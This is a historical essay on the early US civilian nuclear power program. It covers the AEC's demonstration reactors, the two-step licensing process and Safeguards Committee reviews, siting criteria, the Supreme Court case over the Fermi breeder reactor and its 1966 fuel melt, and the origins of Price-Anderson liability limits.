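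Hallam ran for about two years. Metal casings kept its liquid sodium coolant out of the graphite blocks. Some of the casings failed, and the plant shut down in September 1964. At Piqua the coolant was an oily organic liquid that left deposits in the core. The reactor stopped for repairs in January 1966 and never restarted, and the AEC ended the operating contract the next year. Because the AEC owned both reactors, most of the loss fell on the government. The Piqua reactor had only supplied steam to the old powerhouse, which Piqua still had.

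These failures seem to have had more to do with reactor design than with government ownership. The AEC also owned the La Crosse reactor, which lasted long enough for the AEC to negotiate its sale to the cooperative that ran the plant, officials told Congress. Pathfinder closed after three and a half years even though its owner had its own money at stake. The three plants still running in 1984 were all ordinary light-water reactors, and the only other plant of that kind, Elk River, had closed.

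### Dresden and Indian Point

Two large utilities built reactors without any money from the program. Commonwealth Edison's group had won the selection board's approval, but in August 1955 it withdrew its request for research aid and went ahead privately. General Electric designed its plant at Dresden, Illinois, which started up in October 1959, ten months before Yankee. Consolidated Edison of New York never applied. Its managers disliked government intrusion and thought private companies should pay for commercial atomic power. In May 1956 the AEC gave it a construction permit for a pressurized-water reactor at Indian Point, about twenty-four miles north of the city, and the plant began operating in 1962. Its first fuel load mixed uranium with thorium, a metal that can be turned into reactor fuel, but the hoped-for benefits did not appear, and the second load had no thorium.

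Both companies still relied on earlier federal spending. General Electric had run a government laboratory that worked on submarine propulsion and based its boiling-water design on research at the AEC's Argonne laboratory. Indian Point used the pressurized-water type that the Navy's program had developed.

Dresden and Indian Point suggest that the country would have had a few large light-water plants by 1962 without the program. Chicago and New York had utilities big enough to finance a reactor alone. The program probably made more difference for groups of smaller companies such as Yankee's, and for designs that no utility would have tried at its own expense. Most of those designs failed, but one of the program's purposes was to test them.

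### What the program achieved by 1962

The AEC wanted to learn which reactor types worked in practice, and by 1963 the light-water reactor had clearly proved the most practical. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) write in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the Department of Energy, that light-water reactors gave the most economical and reliable service in both the AEC's experiments and its demonstration plants. They say the AEC concentrated on light-water reactors after the other types failed in the second round.

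The dates do not fit that account well. On August 23, 1962, the AEC invited proposals for another set of plants, this time large ones of proven design. Yankee was the only demonstration plant already running. Hallam started up two days later, and Piqua the following June. The AEC had results from its small experimental reactors, but it favored light water before the demonstration plants had allowed a real comparison.

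*Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, a RAND Corporation paper (Allen 1976), finds that the government chose the pressurized-water reactor, a type of light-water reactor, in 1953 because it promised reliable power soon, not cheap power in the long run. The Shippingport project began outside any coordinated AEC plan, according to *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, an American Nuclear Society article. Other reactor types then had to overcome the light-water reactor's head start, and most of them got one small plant each. Their failures showed that those plants did not work well, but they are weaker evidence about what the designs could have become with as much investment as the light-water reactor received.

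Allen also criticizes the AEC for failing to separate experiments from demonstrations, and for making arrangements that did not always suit its technical aims. At Hallam, for example, the reactor type had almost no operating record, and operators of an experimental plant need time to shut it down, take equipment apart and fix it. Yet under the contract, the plant's primary purpose was to produce as much electricity as possible, and a Nebraska public utility had to run it. Allen does credit the AEC with dividing its support among several projects, so that no single failure could halt the effort.

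The government spent more than the fixed sums suggest. The federal National Reactor Innovation Center's *History* puts total American spending on civilian nuclear research, development and demonstration through 1962 at about $11 billion in 2017 dollars, with 58 percent from the AEC and 42 percent from industry. These figures cover much more than the demonstration program, but industry's share was still substantial for a business that had barely begun to earn money.

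The program did not bring the orders manufacturers had hoped for. In its November 1962 report to President Kennedy, the AEC admitted that its 1950s programs had fostered an "over-capitalized and under-used" industry. Companies had prepared to build reactors that utilities were not buying. Demand abroad had also weakened, because by 1960 Europe had more coal than expected and cheap oil from the Middle East. Federal spending on demonstration reactors had been falling since Eisenhower's second term.

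The subsidies also had not removed the main obstacle, which was cost. They helped pay for particular first plants, but a utility ordering a later plant without a subsidy would have to justify the full price against coal. Yankee and Dresden had shown that a private company could build and run a reactor, but they had not shown that its electricity would be cheaper than coal power. Because the AEC had encouraged so many designs, manufacturers had little chance to cut costs by building the same plant repeatedly.

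The AEC's forecasts gave utilities another reason to wait. In February 1960 it had predicted that nuclear power would be competitive by 1968 in regions where other fuel was expensive. A utility that believed this could put off ordering until then. The August 1962 invitation did lead to the Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre plants, but each received a capped federal contribution. Gillespie and colleagues date the first fully commercial orders to 1963, when manufacturers began to offer complete plants at a fixed price.

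## Two-step reactor licensing and independent safety review

Dresden and Indian Point did without the AEC's research money, but like every power reactor they needed its permission. The 1954 Act required a company to get a construction permit before it built a plant and an operating license before it loaded fuel, and several years usually passed between the two. Harold Price, an AEC lawyer, led the small group that wrote the first detailed rules in 1955. Congress and the AEC kept adding to the rules into the 1960s.

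### From filing to full power

Walker describes the procedure as it stood in 1964. A utility began by meeting informally with the AEC's regulatory staff to discuss possible sites. The staff explained what it would need to know about the nearby population, earthquakes, weather and groundwater. The staff could reject a bad site at this stage, before anyone had spent much money. When Jamestown, New York, offered a location for a small AEC reactor, the staff turned it down before the city had made a formal proposal. City officials complained that the AEC was applying requirements that had not existed when the talks began.

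The main part of the formal application was a hazards summary report, which the AEC had required for its own reactors since 1951. The company used the report to describe the reactor, the site and the safety equipment. It also listed the accidents it thought could happen and estimated how much radioactive material each would release. The report was preliminary at this stage because the design was not finished.

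Two groups then reviewed the application separately. The AEC staff checked the site, the calculations and the containment, the sealed building meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The staff usually found gaps, which it settled in meetings with the company and the reactor manufacturer. It also asked other agencies for advice, including the Geological Survey on earthquakes and the Weather Bureau on winds. Meanwhile the Safeguards Committee, a group of part-time outside experts, sent the application to a subcommittee before discussing it as a full committee. It then wrote to the AEC chairman with its opinion, often listing problems to solve before the plant ran.

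A three-member licensing board then held a public hearing. The five commissioners could review the board's decision, and if they let it stand, the AEC issued the construction permit.

During construction, the company completed the design and submitted a final hazards summary report. The staff and the Safeguards Committee then reviewed the plant again. The commissioners ordered a second hearing only if an opponent asked for one or they thought the public interest required it. The AEC often first issued a provisional operating license, which limited the reactor's power for up to eighteen months while the staff watched how it performed.

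Reactor operators needed licenses too. Strauss had told the Joint Committee that licensing them would burden the AEC and that plant managers should answer for their own staff. Two committee members objected that pulling the wrong lever could endanger a whole community, and Strauss gave in. The AEC tested operators' skill and health, as the government did with pilots, but left it to employers to judge their reliability. When Price drafted the rule in 1955, it immediately affected four people, who ran a research reactor at a North Carolina college.

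### The legal tests and the provisional permit

The 1954 Act required "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Price's rules turned this into a licensing test of whether the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the applicant would obey the regulations. The applicant also had to be technically and financially qualified, and the license could not be "inimical" to national defense or public health and safety. The financial test was meant to protect safety because members of the Joint Committee feared that a company short of money would take shortcuts in construction.

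None of these tests was numerical. In practice, a plant passed if the AEC's engineers and outside advisers were satisfied with it. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, wrote to Senator Hickenlooper in 1956 that an absolutely safe reactor was no more possible than an absolutely safe oil refinery. The AEC tried to reduce the chance of a serious accident to what he called a reasonable minimum.

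A commercial, or class 103, license required a reactor to have "practical value," which the AEC and the Joint Committee interpreted as being economically competitive with other sources of energy. No early nuclear plant was, so nearly all of them received class 104 licenses, which also covered reactors for medical treatment and university research. The Act's call for minimum regulation of class 104 reactors therefore applied to the designs with the least operating experience.

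Even reasonable assurance was hard to give for a reactor that existed only in outline. The rules therefore let the AEC issue a provisional construction permit when some technical information was missing, if it had reasonable assurance that the company could build the plant without "undue risk" to the public and would supply the information later. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that all the power demonstration reactors would probably need one of these permits, which made the apparent exception the normal procedure.

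The AEC had practical reasons for this. Experiments still under way could change a design substantially, and a company that waited for all the results might never start. The permit also came with an allocation of government fuel, and without that assurance few investors would have paid for construction. But the gaps in knowledge were large. In 1957 Rogers McCullough, chairman of the Safeguards Committee, noted, for example, that engineers did not fully know how steel behaved under stress in a reactor or how water would react with hot uranium and zirconium.

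### How the Safeguards Committee worked

The Safeguards Committee grew out of a panel that the AEC set up in June 1947 to review its own reactors. The physicist Edward Teller chaired the panel for six years, and friends who wanted faster progress called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention."

Teller thought reactors could not be made safe by trial and error, as other machines usually were. A badly made car might kill a few people, but a reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a city. The trials therefore had to take place on paper. The panel asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would prevent it. If its members could then think of a plausible accident that was worse than any the designer had considered, they judged the analysis inadequate.

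This method needed no accident statistics, which was useful because almost none existed. It also made designers think about failure before they built anything. But it depended on the imagination of a few people, and it did not estimate how likely an accident was. The first engineer on the panel thought safeguards should rest on experience instead of theory, and he resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. In 1958 a member pointed out that the committee always assumed the worst credible accident would happen but had never analyzed its probability.

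In 1953 the AEC merged Teller's panel with a second one, on reactor locations, to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Private applications soon gave the committee more work than its part-time members could handle, and in 1955 the AEC created its own hazards staff. The staff began with a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries, and within a year it had fourteen professionals.

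The two reviews were not always independent. From 1956 to 1957 McCullough, on leave from Monsanto, led the AEC staff's hazards evaluation while still chairing the Safeguards Committee. Mazuzan and Walker report that this worried some committee members.

### What changed in 1957

At first, the AEC met with applicants in private and treated the staff's analysis and the committee's reports as internal documents. The public could ask for a hearing, but people usually learned enough to do so only after the AEC had issued the permit.

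After the AEC withheld an unfavorable committee report on the Fermi breeder reactor, Senator Anderson sought to make it publish the committee's reports and hold a hearing on every application. Price replied that hearings would waste time and that experts would write less candidly for the public. As a compromise, the AEC offered in December 1956 to publish a staff analysis before issuing a permit and to hold a hearing if anyone asked for one.

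Anderson was not satisfied. The AEC and the industry badly needed a bill to protect companies from accident claims, so he attached his requirements to it. The AEC accepted them reluctantly, and they became law in September 1957. They made the Safeguards Committee a statutory body that had to review every power and test reactor and publish its conclusions. They also required the AEC to hold a public hearing on every application, even if nobody opposed it. Representative Holifield tried to bar the AEC from licensing a plant when the committee's report was adverse, but the House voted his amendment down. The AEC could therefore still approve a plant over the committee's objections, though the published report might embarrass it.

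The committee's reviews and the hearings had mixed results. The committee had to reconcile the views of ten to fifteen experts in its published letters, which Mazuzan and Walker describe as rather bland. Apart from the Fermi case, no member of the public contested an application at the hearings between September 1957 and the summer of 1962. By the time a hearing began, the staff and the company already agreed that the plant should have its license.

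This left the AEC's hearing examiner, a lawyer named Samuel Jensch, to ask the hard questions himself. He had no training in reactor engineering, and the rules barred him from consulting the AEC's experts in private. In 1960 the Yankee company proposed minor design changes after the Safeguards Committee had approved its operating license. The staff testified that the changes would not affect safety, but Jensch suspended the hearing until the committee had looked at them, which took forty-five days. Later that year, in a case about a General Electric reactor, the AEC decided that its staff could approve changes that raised no significant new hazard.

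### How far from a city

Location was the only safety question on which the AEC tried to give applicants numbers. Utilities wanted plants near their customers to save on transmission lines, but distance was the simplest way to protect people from an accident.

In 1948 Teller's panel adopted a rule for the exclusion zone, the area around a reactor that its owner had to control. The radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, so a reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat needed a radius of one mile. The panel assumed an accident in which half of the reactor's radioactive fission products escaped into the open air.

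This rule would have kept large plants far from cities. Dresden, which produced 630,000 kilowatts of heat, would have needed a radius of 7.9 miles. Containment offered a way around the problem, because a plant could stand closer to people if a strong building could hold in most of the radioactive material. General Electric first used containment in the early 1950s for a reactor at West Milton, New York.

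Clifford Beck, a physicist on Price's staff, worked out new criteria on this basis. He started from a "maximum credible accident," in which a large cooling pipe broke, the water escaped and the fuel melted. Half of the reactor's radioactive iodine would enter the containment, which would hold but leak 0.1 percent of its contents a day. About 0.008 percent would leak out in two hours, so no more than one part in 24,000 of the reactor's iodine would reach the outside air in that time.

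Beck then set the edge of the exclusion zone so that a person there would receive no more than 25 rem, a unit of radiation dose, to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid gland, where iodine collects, in those two hours. Around this zone lay a second one with few residents. A person at its outer edge could receive no more than the same doses over the whole accident. The nearest town of more than 25,000 people had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than that edge.

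The table compares the two methods for three plants. The first column of distances comes from applying the 1948 formula to each plant's heat output, and the other figures are from Mazuzan and Walker.

| Plant | Heat output (megawatts) | Radius under 1948 rule (miles) | Radius under 1962 criteria (miles) | Actual radius (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 630 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Indian Point | 585 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
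| Elk River | 58 | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Beck's staff wrote the 1962 criteria to describe what the AEC had been approving, so the close fit between the criteria and the actual distances is not independent evidence that the sites were safe. Indian Point fell short of the criteria, but the AEC accepted its double containment as compensation.

The result also depended heavily on the assumptions. In 1958, the company behind Elk River estimated that a person at the edge of the exclusion zone could receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid over eight hours, assuming that all the iodine got into the containment. The Safeguards Committee approved the site anyway, on condition that the containment met its specified leak rate and the company acquired more land. The 300-rem limit was also arbitrary. The AEC's director of biology and medicine told the committee that there was no generally accepted figure for the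 thyroid, and a scientist at Oak Ridge argued for 150.

The Safeguards Committee opposed putting such numbers into a regulation because the public might think them more certain than they were. Utilities and manufacturers objected that the draft relied too much on distance and too little on engineering. Beck answered that an imperfect yardstick was better than none and that companies would do research to improve on it. The AEC published the criteria as guides in June 1962, moved the sample calculation to a separate paper, and adopted whole passages from a draft by the industry's trade association. I think Beck had the better case, because even rough numbers let outsiders see what the AEC was assuming.

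### The licensing boards of 1962

The Joint Committee's staff thought the main defect of the hearings was that nobody with technical training checked the AEC staff's work. In 1961 it proposed a permanent board, appointed by the President, whose licensing decisions would be final. The AEC preferred to keep its hearing examiners. At a hearing that June, Commissioner Loren Olson confirmed a rumor that the examiner now had a technical assistant. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, asked why the AEC did not give the examiner a second one and call them a board. Olson thought the idea had merit as long as the AEC stayed in charge.

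Congress passed the compromise in August 1962. The AEC could appoint boards with two technical experts and one member experienced in legal procedure, and the commissioners could review the boards' decisions. The same law dropped the compulsory hearing on the operating license. This saved time, but the only guaranteed hearing now took place while the design was still incomplete.

Some boards soon began to examine each reactor from scratch, conducting a third technical review after those by the staff and the Safeguards Committee. In 1965 a panel drawn largely from the nuclear industry and its consultants told the AEC that the third review added nothing to safety. The AEC then instructed boards not to repeat the technical review in uncontested cases, but only discouraged them from doing so in contested ones.

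### Where the two-step process broke down

By the time a company applied for its operating license, it had spent most of the money for the plant. AEC officials saw this as an advantage because it gave the owner a strong incentive to solve the remaining safety problems. But it also put pressure on the AEC, because rejecting the owner's solutions would leave a finished plant idle. It is hard to tell how often this pressure affected a decision, since the staff and the companies settled most of their differences in private.

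The variety of designs made the reviews slow. Price told the Joint Committee in 1956 that writing comprehensive standards would be fruitless until certain types of reactor had proved themselves. Ordinary boilers had taken more than a century to get a widely accepted safety code. Until a similar code existed for reactors, the staff had to judge each plant individually.

The review staff was also small. In 1960, two branches with a total of fifteen engineers and physicists handled all the reactor applications, with one or two people responsible for each. This was enough for the handful of plants then planned, but not for the orders that began to arrive in the mid-1960s.

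Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, count the reactors waiting for a construction permit at the end of each year. There were 4 in 1965, 15 in 1966 and 26 in 1967. The number fell to 15 in 1968 but rose to 27 by 1970, although utilities ordered fewer than half as many reactors in 1969 and 1970 as in 1966 and 1967. Over the same five years, the number waiting for an operating license rose from 3 to 26.

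Construction permits also took longer to get. In 1965 the industry panel found that a utility had to allow at least a year between choosing a site and getting its permit, and thought six months was achievable. By 1970, according to Walker, the staff took more than eighteen months on average just to process an application. The AEC had more than doubled its staff of 32 licensing engineers by the end of 1967, but then federal hiring limits took effect. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent.

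Utilities blamed excessive caution. One executive called the process a modern Spanish Inquisition. In 1968 an industry audience gave a standing ovation to a congressman who suggested, half in jest, that Congress abolish the Safeguards Committee. Peter Morris, who ran reactor licensing, replied that his staff could issue an uncontested permit within seven months of receiving a perfect application but had never received one. Reactors were also getting larger and more complicated.

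Opponents of nuclear power took part in more hearings late in the decade, but they do not seem to have been the main cause of delay. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that before 1970 opponents had only a minor effect on costs, and that most of the increase came from bottlenecks in construction, equipment supply and licensing. They find that after 1970, new requirements that opponents had helped bring about, such as environmental reviews and stricter safety standards, mattered more.

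### One license instead of two

In 1989 the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's licensing work, created an alternative called Part 52, which let a company apply for a combined license to build and operate a plant. A manufacturer could get a standard design approved in advance, and a utility could do the same for a site. The combined license would list the inspections and tests the finished plant had to pass. Before fuel loading, the NRC would check that the plant had passed them, without reopening settled questions.

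The combined license was meant to fix the main faults of the two-step process. The NRC would decide the safety questions before the owner spent most of the money, and one review of a design could serve many plants.

The NRC issued the first combined licenses in 2012, for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two at the Summer plant in South Carolina. By 2018 it had licensed fourteen reactors this way. As of 2026, only the two at Vogtle are complete. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. The owners of Summer stopped construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and work on the other ten never began.

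Licensing was probably not the main reason for this record. Cheap natural gas and weak growth in electricity demand had made new nuclear plants unattractive by the time most of the licenses arrived. But Vogtle showed a limit of the new process. The NRC had approved its reactor design, yet the builders started work with much of the detailed engineering unfinished, and each departure from the licensed design could require a license amendment.

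The old two-step process remained available, and some developers of new reactor types have gone back to it. TerraPower applied in 2024 for a permit to construct a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, planning to seek its operating license later. With the permit, it could start building before finishing the design, as utilities could in the 1950s.

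## The Supreme Court case over the Fermi breeder reactor

The main legal challenge to the two-step process concerned another sodium-cooled reactor, the Fermi plant in Michigan. In August 1956 the AEC gave a group of companies a permit to start building it, although the Safeguards Committee had written that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run safely at its site. Three labor unions challenged the permit, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1961.

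Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, organized the project through two companies. Atomic Power Development Associates, a nonprofit group of forty-two utilities, manufacturers and engineering firms, designed the reactor, with the physicist Hans Bethe as a consultant. The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) would build, own and run it. PRDC chose a site at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC counted two million people living within thirty miles of the site.

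### Why a breeder was harder to judge

Fermi's core of enriched uranium sat inside a blanket of uranium-238, where spare neutrons would make plutonium. The reactor was supposed to produce about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it used. This required fast neutrons, so the designers left out the moderator. They cooled the core with liquid sodium, which carries heat very well and stays liquid at high temperatures without being pressurized. But sodium can burn or explode on contact with air or water, so the designers put a second sodium loop between the radioactive sodium and the water in the steam generators.

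Controlling the reactor was a greater worry. Engineers want a chain reaction to slow down as the core heats up, because the reactor then partly regulates itself. In EBR-I, the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho, the reaction sometimes sped up instead. To study the problem, scientists raised the reactor's power in November 1955 while cutting the flow of coolant. The operator misunderstood a signal and began a slow shutdown. The chief scientist hit the fast shutdown control, but within two seconds part of the core had melted. Mazuzan and Walker report that, according to later analysis, the reaction had sped up because fuel rods bent in the heat.

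Melting was especially dangerous in a fast reactor because the fuel needed no moderator. If enough melted fuel collected at the bottom of the vessel, the chain reaction could start again. In March 1956 a physicist working for PRDC described three hypothetical accidents to a subcommittee of the Safeguards Committee. In one, the sodium boiled away and the surrounding blanket compressed the core, releasing as much energy as five tons of TNT. He had not yet calculated the energy of the other two, one of which began with melted fuel. The finished containment could hold an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, which was more than any expert witness in the later case thought likely.

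### The June 1956 letter and the conditional permit

The full Safeguards Committee met on June 3 and sent its opinion to the AEC's general manager three days later. It knew of no evidence that the reactor was unsafe for the site, but found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that it was safe. The committee wanted proof that the EBR-I instability could not occur in the new design, and evidence that the containment would survive a melted core. It also wanted results from EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder that the AEC planned to start in 1959, about when PRDC hoped to start Fermi. The committee found it "impossible to say" whether the answers would arrive in time, even if the AEC sped up its research.

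Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee, told AEC staff that the letter was a compromise. He was about 95 percent confident in the research program, but some members were as little as 50 percent confident. In a follow-up letter, he called the lack of a prototype the only serious safety argument against a license. New technologies always produced surprises, he wrote, and many of them concerned "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety.

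The letter became public in pieces. On June 28 Strauss, the AEC chairman, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the plant's groundbreaking on August 8, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Commissioner Murray read the committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee while asking for more research money. He also told Senator Anderson about the conclusions because he feared the AEC would ignore them. The AEC considered the letter an internal document and sent it to Anderson with a request to keep it confidential, but he refused it on those terms. The AEC also refused a copy to the governor of Michigan, though Harold Price, its head of licensing, had already given one to PRDC. The AEC released the letter in October.

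Price's staff agreed with the committee about what was unknown but was more optimistic that PRDC would find the answers before the plant was ready. By then PRDC had promised to run many of the tests the committee wanted. On August 1 the commissioners approved the permit three to one. Murray voted no after confirming that the committee had not changed its view. Harold Vance, who voted yes, said the AEC was doing something "that we ordinarily would not do," and wanted the announcement to call the permit "conditional."

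Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, and Representative Holifield asked the President to have the permit withdrawn. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, was less troubled, and told his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against their advice because it clearly intended to tie the project to the research program. That seems a fair reading of the letter, which never advised the AEC to refuse a construction permit, but the AEC made its decision look worse by hiding the advice.

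### The unions' challenge

On August 31, the automobile, electrical and paper workers' unions, which had many members around Detroit and Toledo, asked the AEC for a hearing. They had political reasons as well as safety concerns, since the labor movement supported public power and 1956 was an election year. Holifield had discussed legal action with a union official on the day the AEC issued the permit, and the Joint Committee's staff director offered informal technical help. Anderson suggested the challenge to Walter Reuther, the automobile workers' leader. Reuther said publicly that he would support the reactor if it proved safe.

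The AEC granted the hearing but refused to suspend the permit. Between January and August 1957, seventeen witnesses gave testimony that filled almost four thousand pages of transcript. Four members of the Safeguards Committee testified that they still agreed with the June letter, though research had advanced since then. Bethe explained that PRDC could vary the reactor's power slightly at low levels and detect an instability long before it became dangerous. Manson Benedict, a more cautious committee member, agreed that such tests could work but wanted to know first what had gone wrong in EBR-I.

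Price instructed AEC employees not to testify voluntarily for the unions and warned AEC consultants that they might be breaking conflict-of-interest laws if they did. No atomic expert volunteered. Midway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the project up to $4.45 million worth of research and other help, but the Joint Committee refused to authorize the money.

The commissioners upheld the permit in December 1958 and again, after the unions objected, in May 1959. PRDC kept building the whole time, so its investment grew while the unions waited for an answer. The unions had argued that a large investment would make it hard for the AEC to say no later.

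### Safe before construction, or before operation?

Both sides agreed that the AEC had to find the reactor safe before letting it run, and that it had to make some finding about safe operation before letting PRDC build it. They disagreed about whether the finding before construction had to be as certain as the one before operation.

The 1954 Act was unclear on this. Section 182, on license applications, required enough information for the AEC to find that a reactor would give the public adequate protection. Section 185, on construction permits, required the AEC to license a finished plant if it would operate in line with the application, the Act and the regulations, and nobody showed good cause for refusing. Section 185 also treated a construction permit as a license "for all other purposes."

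The AEC's regulation on provisional permits required only reasonable assurance about the "general type" of reactor proposed. In 1959 the commissioners made this finding "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit," a phrase they added after the unions attacked their earlier wording.

The phrase counted against them in the federal appeals court, which ruled for the unions by two to one in June 1960. Edgerton (1960), writing for the majority in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States*, treated the phrase as a sign that the AEC was no longer sure the reactor could run safely. He held that the Act required the full safety finding before construction, so predictions about future research were not enough.

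His best evidence was an exchange in the Senate in 1954. Hubert Humphrey had proposed an amendment to stop the AEC from issuing construction permits before it completed the procedures for a license. He feared that once a company had spent its money, the AEC would be under pressure to let the plant run. Senator Hickenlooper, who was managing the bill, assured him that a permit and a license were "equivalent" and that section 182 applied directly to permits. Humphrey then withdrew the amendment.

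Edgerton shared Humphrey's fear. PRDC expected to spend about $44 million. If it did so without assurance that the reactor would be safe, he wrote, the pressure to allow operation "will be great and may be irresistible." He also held that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to put a reactor near so many people.

Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, dissented. He thought the companies knew they were gambling and could afford to lose. He conceded that a large investment might subtly influence a decision about a television license, but he could not believe that commissioners under oath would endanger the public to save an investment. If they did, he thought, the courts could still stop them.

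The ruling ordered construction to stop within fifteen days and cast doubt on the AEC's other permits. PRDC obtained a stay and kept building. On June 12, 1961, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by seven votes to two.

Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that section 185 plainly made construction and operation separate steps, with the decision about operation coming after construction. Utility witnesses had complained to Congress in 1954 that under the bill a company could build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it, but Congress left the bill as it was. The Court also deferred to the AEC's reading of its own regulation, since a safety problem that looked insoluble at the start might be solved during construction. It found nothing in the Act about "compelling reasons."

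Two of Brennan's arguments were weaker. The Joint Committee's report on the 1954 bill stated that section 185 required the AEC to issue a license if the owner built the plant according to the permit. Brennan supposed this was "inadvertent." He also argued that Congress had accepted the two-step procedure by never changing it. But Anderson had already complained to the government's lawyer, Archibald Cox, that the Joint Committee had held back its criticism only because the case was in court.

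Brennan noted that the AEC had no authority to consider PRDC's investment when deciding on an operating license. PRDC had accepted the risk that it might never get one "with its eyes open." The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe.

Justice Douglas dissented in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*, joined by Justice Hugo Black. Like the appeals court, Douglas relied on Hickenlooper's assurances to Humphrey. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, the momentum would favor the applicant over the public. That momentum would come both from the company's wish to save its investment and from the regulator, because no agency wanted to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

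Brennan had the better reading of section 185, because Congress would hardly have listed so many conditions for a license that was already certain. But he did not really answer Douglas's point about the pressure, because an investment can still influence commissioners who may not legally consider it.

### Did the investment decide the license?

The AEC did license the finished reactor, as the appeals court had thought likely, but slowly. *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Mueller 1969) gives the dates. The reactor started up on August 23, 1963, and PRDC tested it at less than one megawatt of heat for more than two years. In December 1965 the AEC allowed it to run at up to 200 megawatts. PRDC then raised the power in steps, to 20 megawatts in January 1966, 67 in April and 100 in July.

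By then the AEC had much of the evidence the Safeguards Committee had asked for. Scientists had given EBR-I a new core with braced fuel rods, which fixed the instability, and EBR-II had been producing electricity since 1964. So the AEC had reasons besides the investment to let Fermi run.

The wider licensing record is consistent with Douglas's argument but doesn't prove it. No licensing board refused an operating license for a commercial power reactor until 1984, when one turned down the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois. The same board approved Byron later that year, after more hearings. This record could reflect pressure to save finished plants, or just owners fixing the faults that reviewers found.

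In the Fermi case, the clearest signs of bias came before construction. Strauss accepted an invitation to the groundbreaking while the application was still pending. Walker and Wellock cite the permit as evidence that the AEC's ambition to promote private reactors could influence its safety judgments. If the AEC had been required to make the full safety finding in 1956, the same commissioners would have made it, with less information than their successors had in 1965. Applying that requirement honestly would have delayed Fermi by years, because the evidence did not exist yet.

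### The fuel melt and the closure

In June 1966 instruments showed that the sodium leaving one fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, was 20 to 25 percent hotter than the sodium leaving others. During a run in August it was 40 to 47 percent hotter. The staff suspected faulty thermometers and moved four assemblies to new positions to check, according to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. They restarted the reactor on October 4.

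The next afternoon, with the reactor at about 15 percent of full power, some temperatures were still too high. The operators also noticed that the control rods were farther out than they should have been at that power. At 3:09 p.m. radiation alarms went off and dampers automatically closed the building's ventilation. The operators then shut the reactor down. Nobody was hurt, and no abnormal amount of radioactivity reached the surroundings.

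Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* puts the damage at nearly 40 percent of one and about 25 percent of the other. A zirconium sheet had come loose and blocked the flow of sodium coolant. Investigators found it crumpled below the core, and news reports mistook it for a beer can left by a builder.

The sheet was part of a safety feature. The designers had worried, as the Safeguards Committee had in 1956, that melted fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. Their solution, which Touran (2022) dates to 1959, was to install metal cones to spread the fuel out and cover the cones with zirconium sheets to protect them from the heat. Two of the six sheets broke free, and the flowing sodium carried them up against the core. The blockage cut off about 97 percent of the coolant to the assemblies that melted.

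The committee had been right to doubt that anyone understood the reactor well enough. The accident was much closer to the kind of surprise Brooks had predicted, and it did not come from the instability the committee feared most. A stricter review in 1956 could not have caught the fault, because the cones were not yet part of the design. Someone reviewing the change in 1959 might have asked what would happen if a sheet came loose. Lochbaum also blames the staff for dismissing months of warnings, since a sodium-cooled reactor in California had shown similar signs before some of its fuel melted in 1959.

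PRDC removed the cones, but the repairs took almost four years. The reactor ran again in July 1970 and reached 200 megawatts that October. In August 1972 the AEC refused to extend its license. The fuel was nearly used up, and the owners had not raised the money for a new core. That November they decided to close the plant. It had cost $85 million, according to Time's *Nuclear Energy*, about twice what PRDC had told the AEC to expect.

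## Accident insurance, government indemnity and the liability limit

The 1966 fuel melt at Fermi harmed nobody outside the plant, but an accident that did could have ruined a much larger company than PRDC. While the government owned every reactor, it carried this risk itself. After 1954, claims would fall on private owners, and perhaps on any company that had supplied a faulty part. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined compulsory private insurance, up to $500 million of government indemnity, and a limit on what anyone would owe for one accident. Congress has since changed who pays and raised the limit, but the basic design is still in force.

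### Why companies wanted more than private insurance

Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1954 that a major accident could do more damage than any contractor or insurance company could pay for. He recognized that it was awkward to ask for government help while industry was demanding less government control. Mazuzan and Walker explain that Congress did not address the problem in the 1954 Act because it had no research to rely on and no private reactor would start running for years.

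Suppliers had the most reason to hesitate. A company that sold one pump or valve would make a small profit once and could lose everything if the part failed, while a utility could expect decades of revenue from its reactor. General Electric wrote clauses into its civilian reactor contracts that let the company stop work if it could not get liability protection.

Some utilities were less worried about insurance at first. In 1955 Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison, told the Joint Committee that the lack of insurance would not delay Indian Point, because the plant would create no risk for three or four years. By March 1956 he said the company would build the reactor but not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start building. Representative Holifield was irritated that companies that had campaigned for private atomic power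 were now "putting their big toe in the water" and asking for an incentive.

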